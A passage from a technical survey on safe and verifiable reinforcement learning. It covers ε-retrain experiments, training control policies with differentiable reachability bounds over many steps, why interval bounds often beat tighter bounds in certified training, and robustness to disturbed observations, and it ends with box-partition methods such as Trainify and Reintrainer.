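The researchers tested PPO, TRPO and the Lagrangian version of each, with and without ε-retrain, on four tasks. In two tasks, simulated running robots called Hopper and HalfCheetah had to stay below a speed limit. In the third, an agent managed a small power network, and in the fourth, an agent steered a robot around obstacles. The researchers ran each of the eight methods 50 times per task, for a total of 1,600 runs, far more than most studies in this field use.

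For the two runners, ε-retrain clearly reduced speeding. It also reduced the reward, which is partly unavoidable because the reward depends on speed. On the power network, it led to fewer violations and faster learning. In navigation, PPO with ε-retrain earned more reward and had fewer collisions, while TRPO with ε-retrain earned more reward but ended with about as many collisions as without it.

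The Lagrangian methods had more mixed results. The table shows the share of training steps in which the agent exceeded its cost limit.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Power network | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian PPO | 57% | 33% | 44% | 46% |
| with ε-retrain | 4% | 0% | 59% | 44% |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 51% | 17% | 58% | 64% |
| with ε-retrain | 25% | 0% | 79% | 56% |

On the power network, ε-retrain increased the time spent over the limit for both algorithms. Starting an episode in an unstable grid produces more violations, at least until the agent learns to recover. Marzari and colleagues report that the agents eventually learned to manage the grid, while the ordinary Lagrangian methods failed to solve the task efficiently. All the methods met their limits by the end of training. For the two runners, the ordinary Lagrangian methods finished with higher rewards, so ε-retrain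 was useful there mainly if violations during training matter.

In his thesis, Marzari extends the method to double deep Q-networks (DDQN), which learn from stored experience. Updates could easily miss the retrain episodes among the other stored experience, so he keeps the first steps of those episodes in a separate memory and draws from both at every update. This improved reward and reduced cost on the two tasks he tried. In a separate test of TRPO on the navigation task, changing the method's settings made only a small difference.

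The main practical restriction is that the program must be able to place the agent in a chosen state. This is usually possible in a simulator, but a real robot cannot return to the state it was in just before a crash. The method also assumes that states near a violation are dangerous. This is doubtful for a power network, where a small change can have a large effect, so the researchers started from the exact recorded states in that case instead of drawing boxes around them.

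## How can computed bounds train a policy over many steps?

The violation penalty applies to one decision at a time, and PPO receives it only as a number in the reward. Computed bounds can cover every state the agent might reach over the next twenty or fifty steps. They are also differentiable, so training can use their gradient directly.

Training a policy with computed bounds over many steps requires a model of the environment, a function f that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The model can be equations of motion or a second neural network trained on recorded movements. A robot steering by laser in an unmapped arena has neither, so the studies in this section use vehicles and drones with known positions and obstacles.

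### From one step to many

The policy π and the model f form a single function, g(x) = f(x, π(x)), which maps each state to the next. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The verifier starts with a box X₀ that contains every possible starting state. Bounding g over X₀ gives a box X₁ that contains every state the system can be in after one step, and bounding g over X₁ gives X₂. Each box encloses the reachable set at its step and is usually larger than that set. If none of the boxes up to step K touches the unsafe region, the policy is safe for K steps in the model, and K is the verified horizon.

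Suppose a robot starts at a position between 0.8 and 1.0, and a wall extends from 1.5 to 2. The policy has one weight w and moves the robot by w times its position, so each step multiplies the position by 1 + w. With w = 0.2, the box of possible positions after three steps runs from 1.38 to 1.73 and overlaps the wall.

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, give an example of a cost for such an overlap. For a computed interval [l, u] and an unsafe interval [a, b], it is

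C = max(u − a, 0) · max(b − l, 0),

which is positive only if the two intervals overlap. Here it is 0.23 × 0.62, or about 0.14. Its derivative with respect to w is about 1.9, so lowering w reduces the cost. At w = 0.14 the box ends at 1.48, just short of the wall, and the cost is zero.

The derivative accounts for w acting at all three steps. It also includes the effect of the weights on the check, which PPO leaves out of its gradient. The update applies to the whole box of starting positions, and the robot doesn't have to hit the wall first.

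### Training on boxes alone

Chaudhury and colleagues train policies entirely in this way, with no external reward. Their loss adds up four kinds of term over the time steps. For a box with lower limits lᵢ and upper limits uᵢ, they are:

- goal distance, which is the distance from the centre of the box to the centre of the goal;
- overlap, which is the volume the box shares with the goal or an obstacle;
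- bound volume, which is the product of the widths uᵢ − lᵢ;
- invariance, which is how far the limits move between one step and the next, counted only from a chosen step onwards.

For a region that extends 0.5 either side of a centre g, the overlap is

Π max( min(uᵢ, gᵢ + 0.5) − max(lᵢ, gᵢ − 0.5), 0 ).

This and its gradient are both zero whenever the box misses the region completely. At the start of training, when the boxes are far from the goal, only the distance term can move them towards it.

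The training program starts with random weights and a box of starting states. In each round, it computes the boxes for all T steps with CROWN, adds up the loss, changes the weights to reduce that loss, and checks whether the policy now meets the specification. The loss consists of penalties, so training can end with a policy that fails the specification, as the paper acknowledges. The final check is still sound for the model, regardless of how the policy was trained.

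For a vehicle that has to pass two obstacles, the paper gives obstacle overlap a loss weight of −15 and goal overlap a weight of 20. Since the program minimises the loss, these weights would reward collisions. The signs are probably swapped, because two of the other experiments give goal overlap a negative weight.

In that experiment, the vehicle started near (0, 1) and had to reach (7, 7). A network with three hidden layers of 16, 32 and 16 units reached the goal in 24 steps after 20,000 rounds of training, and all 24 boxes avoided both obstacles. The simple linear policy had failed this test because its boxes were too loose. The method also worked on a simplified drone model with six state variables, where the boxes avoided two obstacles over 20 steps.

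An earlier method also trained on reachable sets but estimated the gradient numerically. On the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system with two variables, it took 187.60 seconds to train, compared with 44.52 seconds using CROWN's differentiable bounds. The earlier method also performed poorly on the vehicle task. The speed comparison covers only one small system, but calculating the gradient directly should help more as the number of weights grows.

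### Two policies that behave alike

The bound-volume term rewards the network for being easy to verify, even if the vehicle's behaviour stays the same. Chaudhury and colleagues tested this by training two policies for the same trip, with weights of 4 and 0.05 on bound volume. Sampled runs of the two were almost identical, but CROWN's boxes were much tighter for the policy trained with a weight of 4. Bounding the other policy as tightly would take a slower method, such as branch and bound.

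This result fits the earlier evidence that the looseness of bounds depends on how a network's weights implement its function. The paper compares only one pair of policies, and only in plots, but the comparison shows that training can make a policy easier to verify without noticeably changing its behavior. This is useful for a vehicle whose obstacles change during operation, because a fast verifier can then recheck the policy immediately. It also means that passing a fast check after such training is not evidence that a policy behaves more safely than one that fails.

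Volume is a slightly misleading measure of how tight a box is. A box 10 wide and 0.001 high has a volume of only 0.01, so training could lower the loss by flattening boxes that are still far too wide. Adding the box's widths in each dimension instead of multiplying them avoids this.

### A horizon that grows during training

Wu and colleagues combine reachable sets with ordinary reinforcement learning. Their policies begin as the product of a standard safe reinforcement learning algorithm, and the later training minimises

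L = L_RL + λ · L_bound,

where L_RL is that algorithm's usual loss and L_bound adds up the overlap costs of the computed boxes. The program sets λ so that the second term stays at a fixed proportion of the first, up to a maximum value of λ. The violation penalty fades as violations become rare, but here the weight on the remaining overlap rises until λ reaches its maximum.

Bounds over 50 steps of an untrained policy would be too loose to guide training, so training starts with a horizon of one step. The program divides the starting region into a grid of cells and computes a box that bounds where each cell can lead. It trains on the cells whose boxes overlap the unsafe region until none are left or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Then it moves on to two steps, and so on up to K. Each phase starts from a policy that already has fairly tight bounds for the earlier steps.

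Training for step 30 can undo what the policy learned for step 12. To prevent this, the program stores each cell that came close to the unsafe region in an earlier phase, along with the step at which this happened. It includes the stored cells in every later update.

Long horizons also use a lot of memory, because differentiating through 50 steps means storing the calculations for 50 copies of the policy and the model. Incremental verification reduces this by splitting the horizon into intervals. The box at the end of one interval becomes the input to the next, and the program differentiates only through the last interval. For lane following with a horizon of 20 steps, 20 rounds of training on a single cell took 24.8 seconds with incremental verification and 185.5 seconds without it. At five steps, there was almost no difference.

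The shortcut has two drawbacks. Restarting from an axis-aligned box loosens the bounds at every cut, and the gradient leaves out how a change in the weights would move the box at the start of the last interval. Wu and colleagues expect the earlier bounds to be tight by then, because previous training phases have already optimized them.

Some starting cells may still be unproved. The program groups them by the kind of violation, for example by which obstacle their boxes hit, and fine-tunes a separate copy of the policy for each group. It repeats this until every starting state has a policy with a proof. When the system runs, it looks up the policy for its starting state and uses it for the whole episode. The process may never finish, because some starting states may have no safe policy.

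### How far the proofs reached

Wu and colleagues compared their method with five safe reinforcement learning algorithms on five simulated tasks. The horizon in the table is the largest number of steps for which the verifier could prove safety from every starting state. Each baseline column gives the best result among the five algorithms, so the two columns may show results from different algorithms.

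| Task | Horizon | Baseline horizon | Reward | Baseline reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Car among moving obstacles | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| 2D drone, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| 2D drone, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| 3D drone | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

The differences in horizon are large, but the measure is strict because a single unproved cell ends the horizon. In lane following, the baselines had horizons of only seven or eight steps, even though the verifier proved between 88.5% and 99.8% of their starting regions safe for all 80 steps.

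Using several policies also helped. The method needed two for the car, four for the 2D drone with fixed obstacles and two with moving obstacles, while each baseline had only one. With a single policy, Wu and colleagues could prove 97.6% and 96.9% of the starting region safe for the two versions of the 2D drone task, and 74.7% for the 3D drone. These single policies would also have fallen short of the full horizon by the table's strict measure. On the 3D drone, the single policy was still far ahead of the baselines. Only 41.1% of the region could be proved safe with the best baseline, and none with the others.

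The baselines were not trained for provability, so the comparison mainly shows that ordinary safe reinforcement learning rarely produces it by accident. It doesn't show which part of the new loss matters most.

The new method lost reward mainly in lane following, where it scored 214 and the best baseline scored 383. The reward at each step is e^(−d), where d is the distance from an ideal state in the middle of the lane at the target speed. Over a 500-step episode, a car would score 214 by staying about 0.85 from that state and 383 by staying about 0.27 from it. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Training may have favored driving that was easier to enclose in boxes, but the published results don't show whether it did.

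### Safe in tests, impossible to verify

In Wu and colleagues' task with a 2D drone and moving obstacles, two of the baselines, both versions of Lagrangian PPO, stayed safe in runs that began from 99.6% of the sampled starting states. The verifier could not prove either policy safe over 50 steps for any part of the starting region. Its longest proofs for the whole region covered three steps for one policy and two for the other.

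Around 0.4% of the ten million sampled starting states led to actual violations. That is tens of thousands of failures, so no sound verifier could have approved the whole region. But if those failures lay close together, an exact verifier could still have approved most of the rest. The 0.0% result therefore probably comes mostly from bounds that grew too loose, although failures scattered through every cell would have the same effect.

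Another baseline, CAP, supports this reading. CAP, which uses a learned model and an adaptive penalty, was slightly less safe in the same tests, at 99.2%, but the verifier could prove 57.1% of its starting region safe. A policy can succeed more often in tests while the verifier can prove less of its behaviour safe, or the reverse.

The new method's policies had no failures from ten million sampled starts in any task, even over full 500-step episodes. The formula for clean samples therefore gives 99% confidence that fewer than one start in two million leads to a violation. The proof for the 2D drone rules out violations from every start, but only for the first 50 steps.

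Both results also depend on the model, because the proofs are about neural networks that approximate the motion of the car or drone. These networks are tiny, with two layers of 6 to 16 ReLUs, and the method does not account for how a real drone differs from them.

### What a finite horizon leaves out

The 2D drone makes a decision every 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps last one second. The 15-step proof for the 3D drone covers 0.3 seconds. A proof over such a horizon does not cover the step that follows, when the drone may already be too close to an obstacle to avoid it.

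For example, with w = 0.14, the robot is provably safe for three steps, and the computed box ends at 1.48. One step later, the box reaches 1.69, which is inside the wall. Training did not penalize this because the loss covered only the first three steps.

A baseline in the study by Wu and colleagues had a similar problem. In the task with a 2D drone and fixed obstacles, MBPPO, which combines constrained PPO with a learned model, stayed safe over 50 steps for 99.9% of sampled starting states, but over 500 steps for only 84.5%.

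An invariant set is a set of states that the system can never leave once it has entered, so we can use one to prove safety with no limit on the number of steps. Checking one step is enough to prove that a set S is invariant, because if g maps every state in S to a state in S, the system also stays in S at every later step. For example, if the robot's weight is −0.1, positions between 0 and 1 move to positions between 0 and 0.9. The interval from 0 to 1 is therefore invariant, and since it does not touch the wall, a robot that starts there stays safe forever.

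Chaudhury and colleagues used the invariance term to find such a set for their vehicle. After 16,400 rounds of training, the box at step 23 lay entirely inside the box at step 22, which proves that the vehicle can never leave the step-22 box. The term only encourages successive boxes to be similar, so the program must separately check that one contains the other. The box was about 5.5 long and 1.0 wide, while the goal region measured 1 by 1, so the vehicle will stay around the goal but not necessarily inside it. If the boxes on the way there also miss every obstacle, the two results prove safety for all time.

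Invariance is usually much harder to prove, because the policy must keep the system inside the set from every state in it, including states it would seldom visit. The set must also be one that some policy can stay inside. The set of all collision-free states is usually not invariant, because it includes states where no action can prevent a crash, such as a drone flying fast towards a wall one centimetre away. Someone has to find a smaller set that leaves out such states.

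Some researchers train for invariance directly. *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (2024) builds the condition for a flat-sided invariant set into the training problem. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (Chung and Kousik, 2025) handles more complicated sets by computing the exact reachable set of a ReLU network.

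Their loss is 1 − r, where r is the factor by which the starting set must be scaled for the states reachable from it to just touch the unsafe region. An r above 1 proves safety. Computing r exactly involves on/off choices that give no useful gradient, so they train on a smoother approximation and run an exact check every five rounds. To train for invariance, they treat everything outside the chosen set as unsafe.

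This worked for a simple system with one position and one velocity. A policy with three hidden units became provably invariant after 625 rounds, in 12.6 seconds. Chung and Kousik found the training very sensitive to its settings, and say it is unclear how to choose a suitable set for more complicated systems. In a separate test that only required avoiding an unsafe region, networks with 240 hidden units took about 48 seconds, most of it spent computing gradients.

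Wu and colleagues concede that their guarantee is clearly weaker than invariance but argue that it is more practical. Their results support this for the tasks they chose, where the policies had no failures in tests at least six times as long as the period the proof covers.

### Unknown and larger systems

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, including Wu and Vorobeychik, have since removed the need for a known model in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026). They learn the model during training and add a margin for its errors using conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound future ones. After training, they run the policy from 1,000 starting states, measure the model's prediction errors, and choose margins that should contain the true path in 90% of new runs.

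They then predict the path from 2,000 further starting states and count how many stay clear of the unsafe region with the margins included. If the share that does so is p, the guaranteed probability of a safe run is

( p − √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ) ) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ),

with N = 2,000 starts, α = 0.1 for the margins and δ = 0.05 for the sampling error. Even if every start passes, this comes to only about 83%. The formula also assumes that the margins are reliable for each individual starting state, whereas conformal prediction normally guarantees this only on average over all of them. The difference is small when nearly every start passes.

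Training combines PPO's reward with a loss on the predicted sets, including their margins, and again lengthens the horizon gradually. In a pole-balancing task, Ma and colleagues report a high guaranteed probability of safety through at least 50 steps, while none of the five baselines had a useful guarantee beyond 20. On the drones, two baselines had guarantees over similarly long horizons, but only because they had learned to hover in place, which earned almost no reward. A verified horizon therefore means little unless the reward is also reported. The method also assumes the agent observes its state perfectly.

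*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents software that passes straight-line bounds from one step to the next without first reducing them to upright boxes, which preserves the relationships between variables. Over ten steps, it was about 100 times as fast as a version of CROWN that bounds all the steps together, and its sets were only slightly looser. For six linked drones with 72 state variables in total, it computed bounds over 100 steps in about 0.2 seconds. The bounds on the position variables were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 sampled runs.

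Their network learns to predict motion or to imitate an existing controller, with a penalty on the total width of the computed sets. The training uses no reward and no unsafe region, and a separate planner handles the obstacles. The penalty made the sets much tighter and reduced accuracy only slightly. This result is based on 1,000 test cases per task and agrees with the comparison of two policies by Chaudhury and colleagues.

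Computed bounds are still loose over long horizons. When Shen and Chou extended a drone controller's test to five times its usual length, the median computed set had 18.6 times the volume of the sampled one. Splitting the starting set into eight pieces reduced this to 6.2. Both figures exclude runs in which the bounds became infinite, which made up 42% of all runs before splitting and 24% after. The guarantees also apply only to the model, which in some tasks is a learned network. Shen and Chou suggest adding conformal margins to cover the model's errors.

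## Does a tighter check train a better policy?

Tighter bounds take more computation, and it is unclear whether they train better policies. Most of the direct evidence comes from image classifiers, where the loosest bounds often gave the best results. There is still good reason to expect tighter bounds to help, because they should give fewer false alarms. A check with a loose bound flags violations that do not exist, and training then changes weights to remove them, as interval training did to the small network that was already safe.

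For an image classifier, the usual property is that no small change to an image changes its label. The precondition region is a box in which every pixel lies within ε of its original value. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves the property. Certified training includes the computed bounds in the loss to raise that share.

### The paradox

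Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained one network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with five kinds of bound. Each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.3. The tightness score comes from a separate network with ordinary training, and a higher score means the bounds prove more.

| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
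|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals at unstable ReLUs only) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (intervals for hidden units, CROWN for the output) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ (two parallel lines around each ReLU) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Intervals won in five of the six combinations of dataset and network that they tried.

Jovanović and colleagues certified each network with the same bounds used to train it, so their result could partly reflect how the networks were certified. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* by certifying every network with the same complete verifier. Training with interval bounds still beat training with CROWN bounds in all four settings, by 10.5 percentage points on MNIST with ε = 0.3 but only about one point with ε = 0.1.

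hBox is provably at least as tight as intervals everywhere, so it certifies every image that intervals certify. The best possible network under hBox must therefore score at least as well as the best under intervals. Training with hBox still ended three points lower than training with intervals, so the training algorithm failed to find that network.

### Why tight bounds are hard to train with

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the loss. One is that it can jump. Take a network with a single adjustable weight,

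y = relu(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1.

For any w between −1 and 1, the true minimum of y is 1, and interval bounds give exactly that. CROWN chooses the lower line under the ReLU by comparing the unit's two limits, w − 1 and w + 1. If w = −0.01, it picks the flat line and gets a lower bound of 1. If w = 0.01, it picks the sloping line and gets 0.01. The bound drops by almost 1 although the policy has hardly changed, and the drop can't be predicted from the gradient at w = −0.01, which is zero. Just above zero, following the gradient raises w all the way to 1 to improve the bound, even though the true minimum was already 1.

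The other property is sensitivity to small weight changes. If the first layer's weights move along a straight line, interval bounds at the output change in straight pieces. CROWN's upper line has slope u/(u − l), and both limits depend on the weights, so each layer adds more ratios. The output bound becomes a ratio of polynomials with degree up to

2 · 3^(H−1) · M^H,

for H hidden layers of M units. With two layers of 64 units, a common size for a policy, the formula gives 24,576. This is a worst case, and the real curve may be much simpler, but such functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

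The five bounds differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot separate these effects. Jovanović and colleagues came closer to separating them by loosening interval bounds, in one version smoothly and in others with jumps. The versions with jumps were always tighter than the smooth one. At one level of looseness, the smooth version reached 73.4% certified accuracy, a version with few jumps reached 78.3%, and one with many jumps reached only 24.9%. Tightness therefore helped as long as the jumps were rare.

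They also tried to repair the tighter bounds, but none of the repairs beat intervals. For instance, removing CROWN's jumps made its bounds much looser.

### What interval training does to a network

Interval bounds have their own cost, which Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, explain using networks without ReLUs. With two layers of weights W₁ and W₂, and inputs that can move by ε, the true radius of the outputs and the interval radius are

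|W₂W₁| · ε and |W₂| · |W₁| · ε.

The first multiplies the layers and then drops the minus signs, so opposite effects can cancel. The second drops the signs first.

Suppose two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, both equal x, and the safe action's lead is 0.3 + 3h₁ − 2h₂, which simplifies to 0.3 + x. If x is within 0.1 of zero, the lead is at least 0.2. But interval bounds treat h₁ and h₂ as if they varied independently, so they give the lead a radius of (3 + 2) × 0.1 = 0.5 and a lower limit of −0.2. Training can raise this limit by shrinking the weights 3 and −2 toward zero, and in general it penalises every large weight, including weights whose effects cancel.

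Here the network loses nothing, because weights of 1 and 0 would compute the same function. With several outputs, there may be no such equivalent weights. The interval radius is exact only if all routes from a given input to a given output have the same sign. When no weight is zero, this condition fixes most of the signs in the combined map. With two inputs and two outputs, one output cannot rise with both inputs while the other rises with the first and falls with the second. With ten of each, the designer could choose only 19 of the 100 signs freely.

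ReLU networks are less restricted, since different units can be active in different regions. But Mao and colleagues found that interval training brings them close to this condition, and that widening them improved certified accuracy while deepening them did not. The bound-volume loss for vehicles has a similar effect.

Training can even reverse which bound is tighter. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) reports that CROWN, with its usual choice of lines, can be looser than interval bounds on networks trained with interval bounds. A tightness score measured on an ordinary network is therefore weak evidence of how tight a bound will be at the end of training.

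The lost flexibility reduces accuracy. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) reports 91.3% ordinary accuracy from ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Interval training with ε = 2/255 lowered this to 67.5%, with a certified accuracy of 56.0%.

### Recovering the benefit of tightness

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, an early compromise that starts training with tight bounds and finishes with loose ones. A weight β on the tighter bound starts at 1 and can fall to 0 during training, leaving only interval bounds.

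More recent methods reduce the influence of the bounds by mixing them with attacks. An attack follows the gradient of the loss to search the box for an input that the network gets wrong. Training on attacks alone gave 88.7% ordinary accuracy in the same CIFAR-10 test and 72.4% accuracy under the strongest attacks. But the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

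SABR, or small-box training, runs an attack and then computes interval bounds only for a small box around the input it found. MTL-IBP, one of a family called expressive losses, uses the whole box but averages two losses:

L = (1 − τ) · L_attack + τ · L_interval.

A small τ keeps most of the network's flexibility. Both methods are unsound during training, because a low loss no longer proves anything about the whole box. The proof comes from a complete verifier that runs after training.

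*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), the latest large comparison, gave every method 300 trials per benchmark to find good settings. Each method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, so the table shows one good compromise per method on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Ordinary, ε = 2/255 | Certified, ε = 2/255 | Ordinary, ε = 8/255 | Certified, ε = 8/255 |
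|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 69.2% | 56.0% | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3% | 60.9% | 52.5% | 34.4% |
| SABR | 80.2% | 64.4% | 56.1% | 34.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% | 54.2% | 35.3% |

For small boxes, the mixed methods are clearly better than plain intervals, and CROWN-IBP is also better. For large boxes, certified accuracy has barely changed since interval training was introduced. The best final value of β was also higher for ε = 2/255 than for ε = 8/255, where it was close to zero. So tighter bounds helped for small boxes, once training had a way to use them.

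These figures are somewhat optimistic because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on the test images, as is common in the field. When they chose settings on separate images for ε = 2/255, every method did worse.

Balauca and colleagues instead smoothed the jumps in the loss by averaging it over many small random changes to the weights. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, this raised CROWN's certified accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, above the 91.2% that intervals reached with ordinary gradients. With ε = 0.3, CROWN improved from 66.7% to 74.3% but remained below the intervals' 77.2%.

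A version that needs less computation averages the gradient over only two altered copies of the network. On a mid-sized network for CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, it certified 59.3% with CROWN bounds, while MTL-IBP certified 56.4%. CROWN needed too much computation for the largest standard network, on which MTL-IBP certifies a higher percentage than either of these. Network size is therefore partly why interval bounds remain, in the words of *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), "the method of choice" for training.

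### Policies with disturbed observations

The closest equivalent in reinforcement learning is a policy that must keep acting well when sensor noise or an attacker makes its observations slightly wrong. Each number in the observed state can be off by up to ε, so the regions are small boxes around the states the agent visits, and no one has to specify forbidden actions.

Researchers disagreed early on about which bounds to use. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) rejected interval bounds as too inaccurate and liable to make training unstable. It used a tighter relaxation to penalise how far the action probabilities could move within the box, a method now called SA. Later that year, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced RADIAL, which used intervals because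 they take little compute.

For a network that predicts the value of each action, RADIAL compares the action taken with every better-looking rival that a disturbance might produce. Each worse action adds the penalty

gap × max(0, its upper limit − the chosen action's lower limit + gap/2),

where the gap is the difference between the two predicted values. Suppose the agent chooses "left", with a value of 5 and limits of 4 and 6. If "forward" has a value of 3 and an upper limit of 4.5, the penalty is 2 × 1.5 = 3. If "forward" has a value of 4.9 and an upper limit of 6.4, the limits overlap more but the penalty is only about 0.25, because confusing two nearly equal actions does little harm. The program adds this to the ordinary loss. For PPO, RADIAL instead uses the lowest possible probability of actions that turned out well and the highest possible probability of those that turned out badly.

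Oikarinen and colleagues report that RADIAL withstood attacks better than SA and took between a tenth and a half as much computation to train. This shows that interval bounds can work for policies, but RADIAL differs from SA in its loss as well as its bounds, so the comparison cannot show which difference helped.

A third method, WocaR-RL (2022), also learns how much reward each action would earn under the worst disturbance and favours actions that remain good. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) compares all three on simulated running and walking robots. It also tests combinations with SA and a new family, RaC, which learns the weight of the penalty during training. The table shows some of the results, giving the reward without disturbance and then the lowest reward under three families of attack.

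| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| RADIAL with SA | 5,272 → 4,614 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 |
| WocaR-RL with SA | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
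| RaC-Radial | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |

The choice of loss matters. Adding SA to WocaR-RL raised its worst result on HalfCheetah from −89 to 4,397. However, every method used the same software library for its bounds, so the study provides no evidence about the effect of tightness. Some scores also vary by more than 1,000 between episodes. Each row reports the agent that did best under attack among several candidates, which inflates the results much as tuning on test images does.

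A better attacker could lower these measured rewards. Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers for each combination of method and robot. Each set took about 1,382 processor-hours, while training the policy took two to three hours. A certificate would make this search unnecessary, but certifying a whole episode is harder than certifying one image because a disturbance changes which states the agent meets later. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the term "certified defense" for RADIAL because training with bounds gives no certificate for unseen data.

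Some methods aim to certify reward. CAROL, from *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (2023), bounds whole episodes using a learned model of the environment. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) adds random noise to the observations instead of propagating bounds, and derives a probabilistic lower limit on the expected reward that holds if the total disturbance over the episode stays within a budget. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains both the policy and the critic on zonotopes, shapes that represent dependencies between variables and so enclose the outputs more tightly than boxes.

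### How far the classifier results carry over

Experiments have shown that training policies with bounds can reduce the damage from disturbed observations, and that both interval and tighter bounds can work. The vehicle and drone experiments showed that training can succeed with linear relaxations over many steps. Looser bounds might sometimes have produced better policies, but this is only an inference from classifiers. Testing it would require training the same policy with the same loss and changing only the bounds.

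The mathematical causes also apply to policies, since the jump in CROWN's bound depends on the ReLU and not on what the network is for. But the balance between CROWN and intervals may differ. Policy networks are often small enough for CROWN to be practical, which removes one of the main advantages of intervals. Small disturbances around a state also resemble the small boxes in which tighter bounds helped classifiers. The robot's wall rule covers a much larger region, and the classifier results give little reason to expect any kind of bound to work well there.

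Longer horizons make both problems worse. Interval bounds can become too loose to use after enough steps, so training requires some tightness. But bounding fifty steps together means passing the bounds through fifty copies of the policy, which creates more places where a tight bound can jump. Wu and colleagues' gradually growing horizon may reduce these jumps as well as looseness, although they did not test its effect on jumps.

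## Can an exact guarantee be kept by moving it outside the network?

An exact check is slow mainly because it has to analyze the neural network. Several research groups therefore prove properties of a simpler object, such as a decision tree or a backup controller, and build the agent so that the proof also applies to its behavior. Most of these proofs are sound but not complete. Almost all of these methods need a model of how the world responds to each action, which is not needed to check a single decision.

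### Dividing the states into boxes

In *Trainify* (2022), Jin, Tian and colleagues divide the state space into a finite number of boxes. The network receives only the lower and upper limits of the box that contains the current state, so it takes the same action everywhere in that box. A verifier can find this action by running the network once per box, and the rest of the proof involves only the equations of motion.

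One of the test tasks is Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Take the box with positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02, and suppose the network's action there is 0.001. The next position is p + v, which lies between 0 and 0.22. The next velocity is

v + 0.001 − 0.0025 · cos(3p),

which lies between −0.0015 and about 0.0189. (The paper prints different velocity limits, which do not follow from its formula.) The verifier draws an arrow from this box to every box that overlaps the result. Once it has done this for every box the car can reach, it has a finite graph, and standard software can check temporal properties on it, such as "the car always reaches the hilltop eventually".

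If a property fails, the program halves the boxes where it failed, trains the network on the new boxes and checks again. It splits only the inputs used in the property, which limits the number of boxes. Some failures are false alarms, because the graph can contain arrows that the real car could not follow. The program splits those boxes anyway, which adds rounds of training and checking.

Jin and colleagues tested Trainify on 16 combinations of network and property across six small control tasks and proved all 16. For policies with ordinary training, the verifier Verisig 2.0 proved 8, but it could not handle six of the others. In simulated runs, which are a fairer comparison, policies with ordinary training violated the property in three of the 16 cases and policies trained with Trainify in none. Rewards were about the same.

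Network size hardly affects how long Trainify's checks take. When the Mountain Car network grew from 16 to 200 units per layer, Trainify's average check went from 26.8 to 29.1 seconds, while Verisig's went from 45.5 to 3,709 seconds. The number of inputs matters much more. Dividing each input into ten slices gives 100 boxes for Mountain Car, which has two inputs, but ten trillion for the laser robot, which has thirteen. CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, has only four state variables and already took 3,266 seconds per check.

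The proof covers the network and the boxes together, so the boxes must stay in place when the policy runs. It also requires deterministic equations of motion that match the real system. The program finds the limits of each step with a general numerical optimiser. If the optimiser missed a true maximum, the graph could lack an arrow that the proof depends on.

### Measuring the distance to a proof

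*Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) introduced Reintrainer, which keeps an ordinary network and verifies it between rounds of training. Reintrainer searches for the strictest version of a safety rule that the policy already satisfies, then measures the gap between that version and the original rule. For example, if the output should be above 0 whenever the input is positive, but the verifier can prove only that it stays above −5, the gap is 5. More training might reduce the gap to 2.

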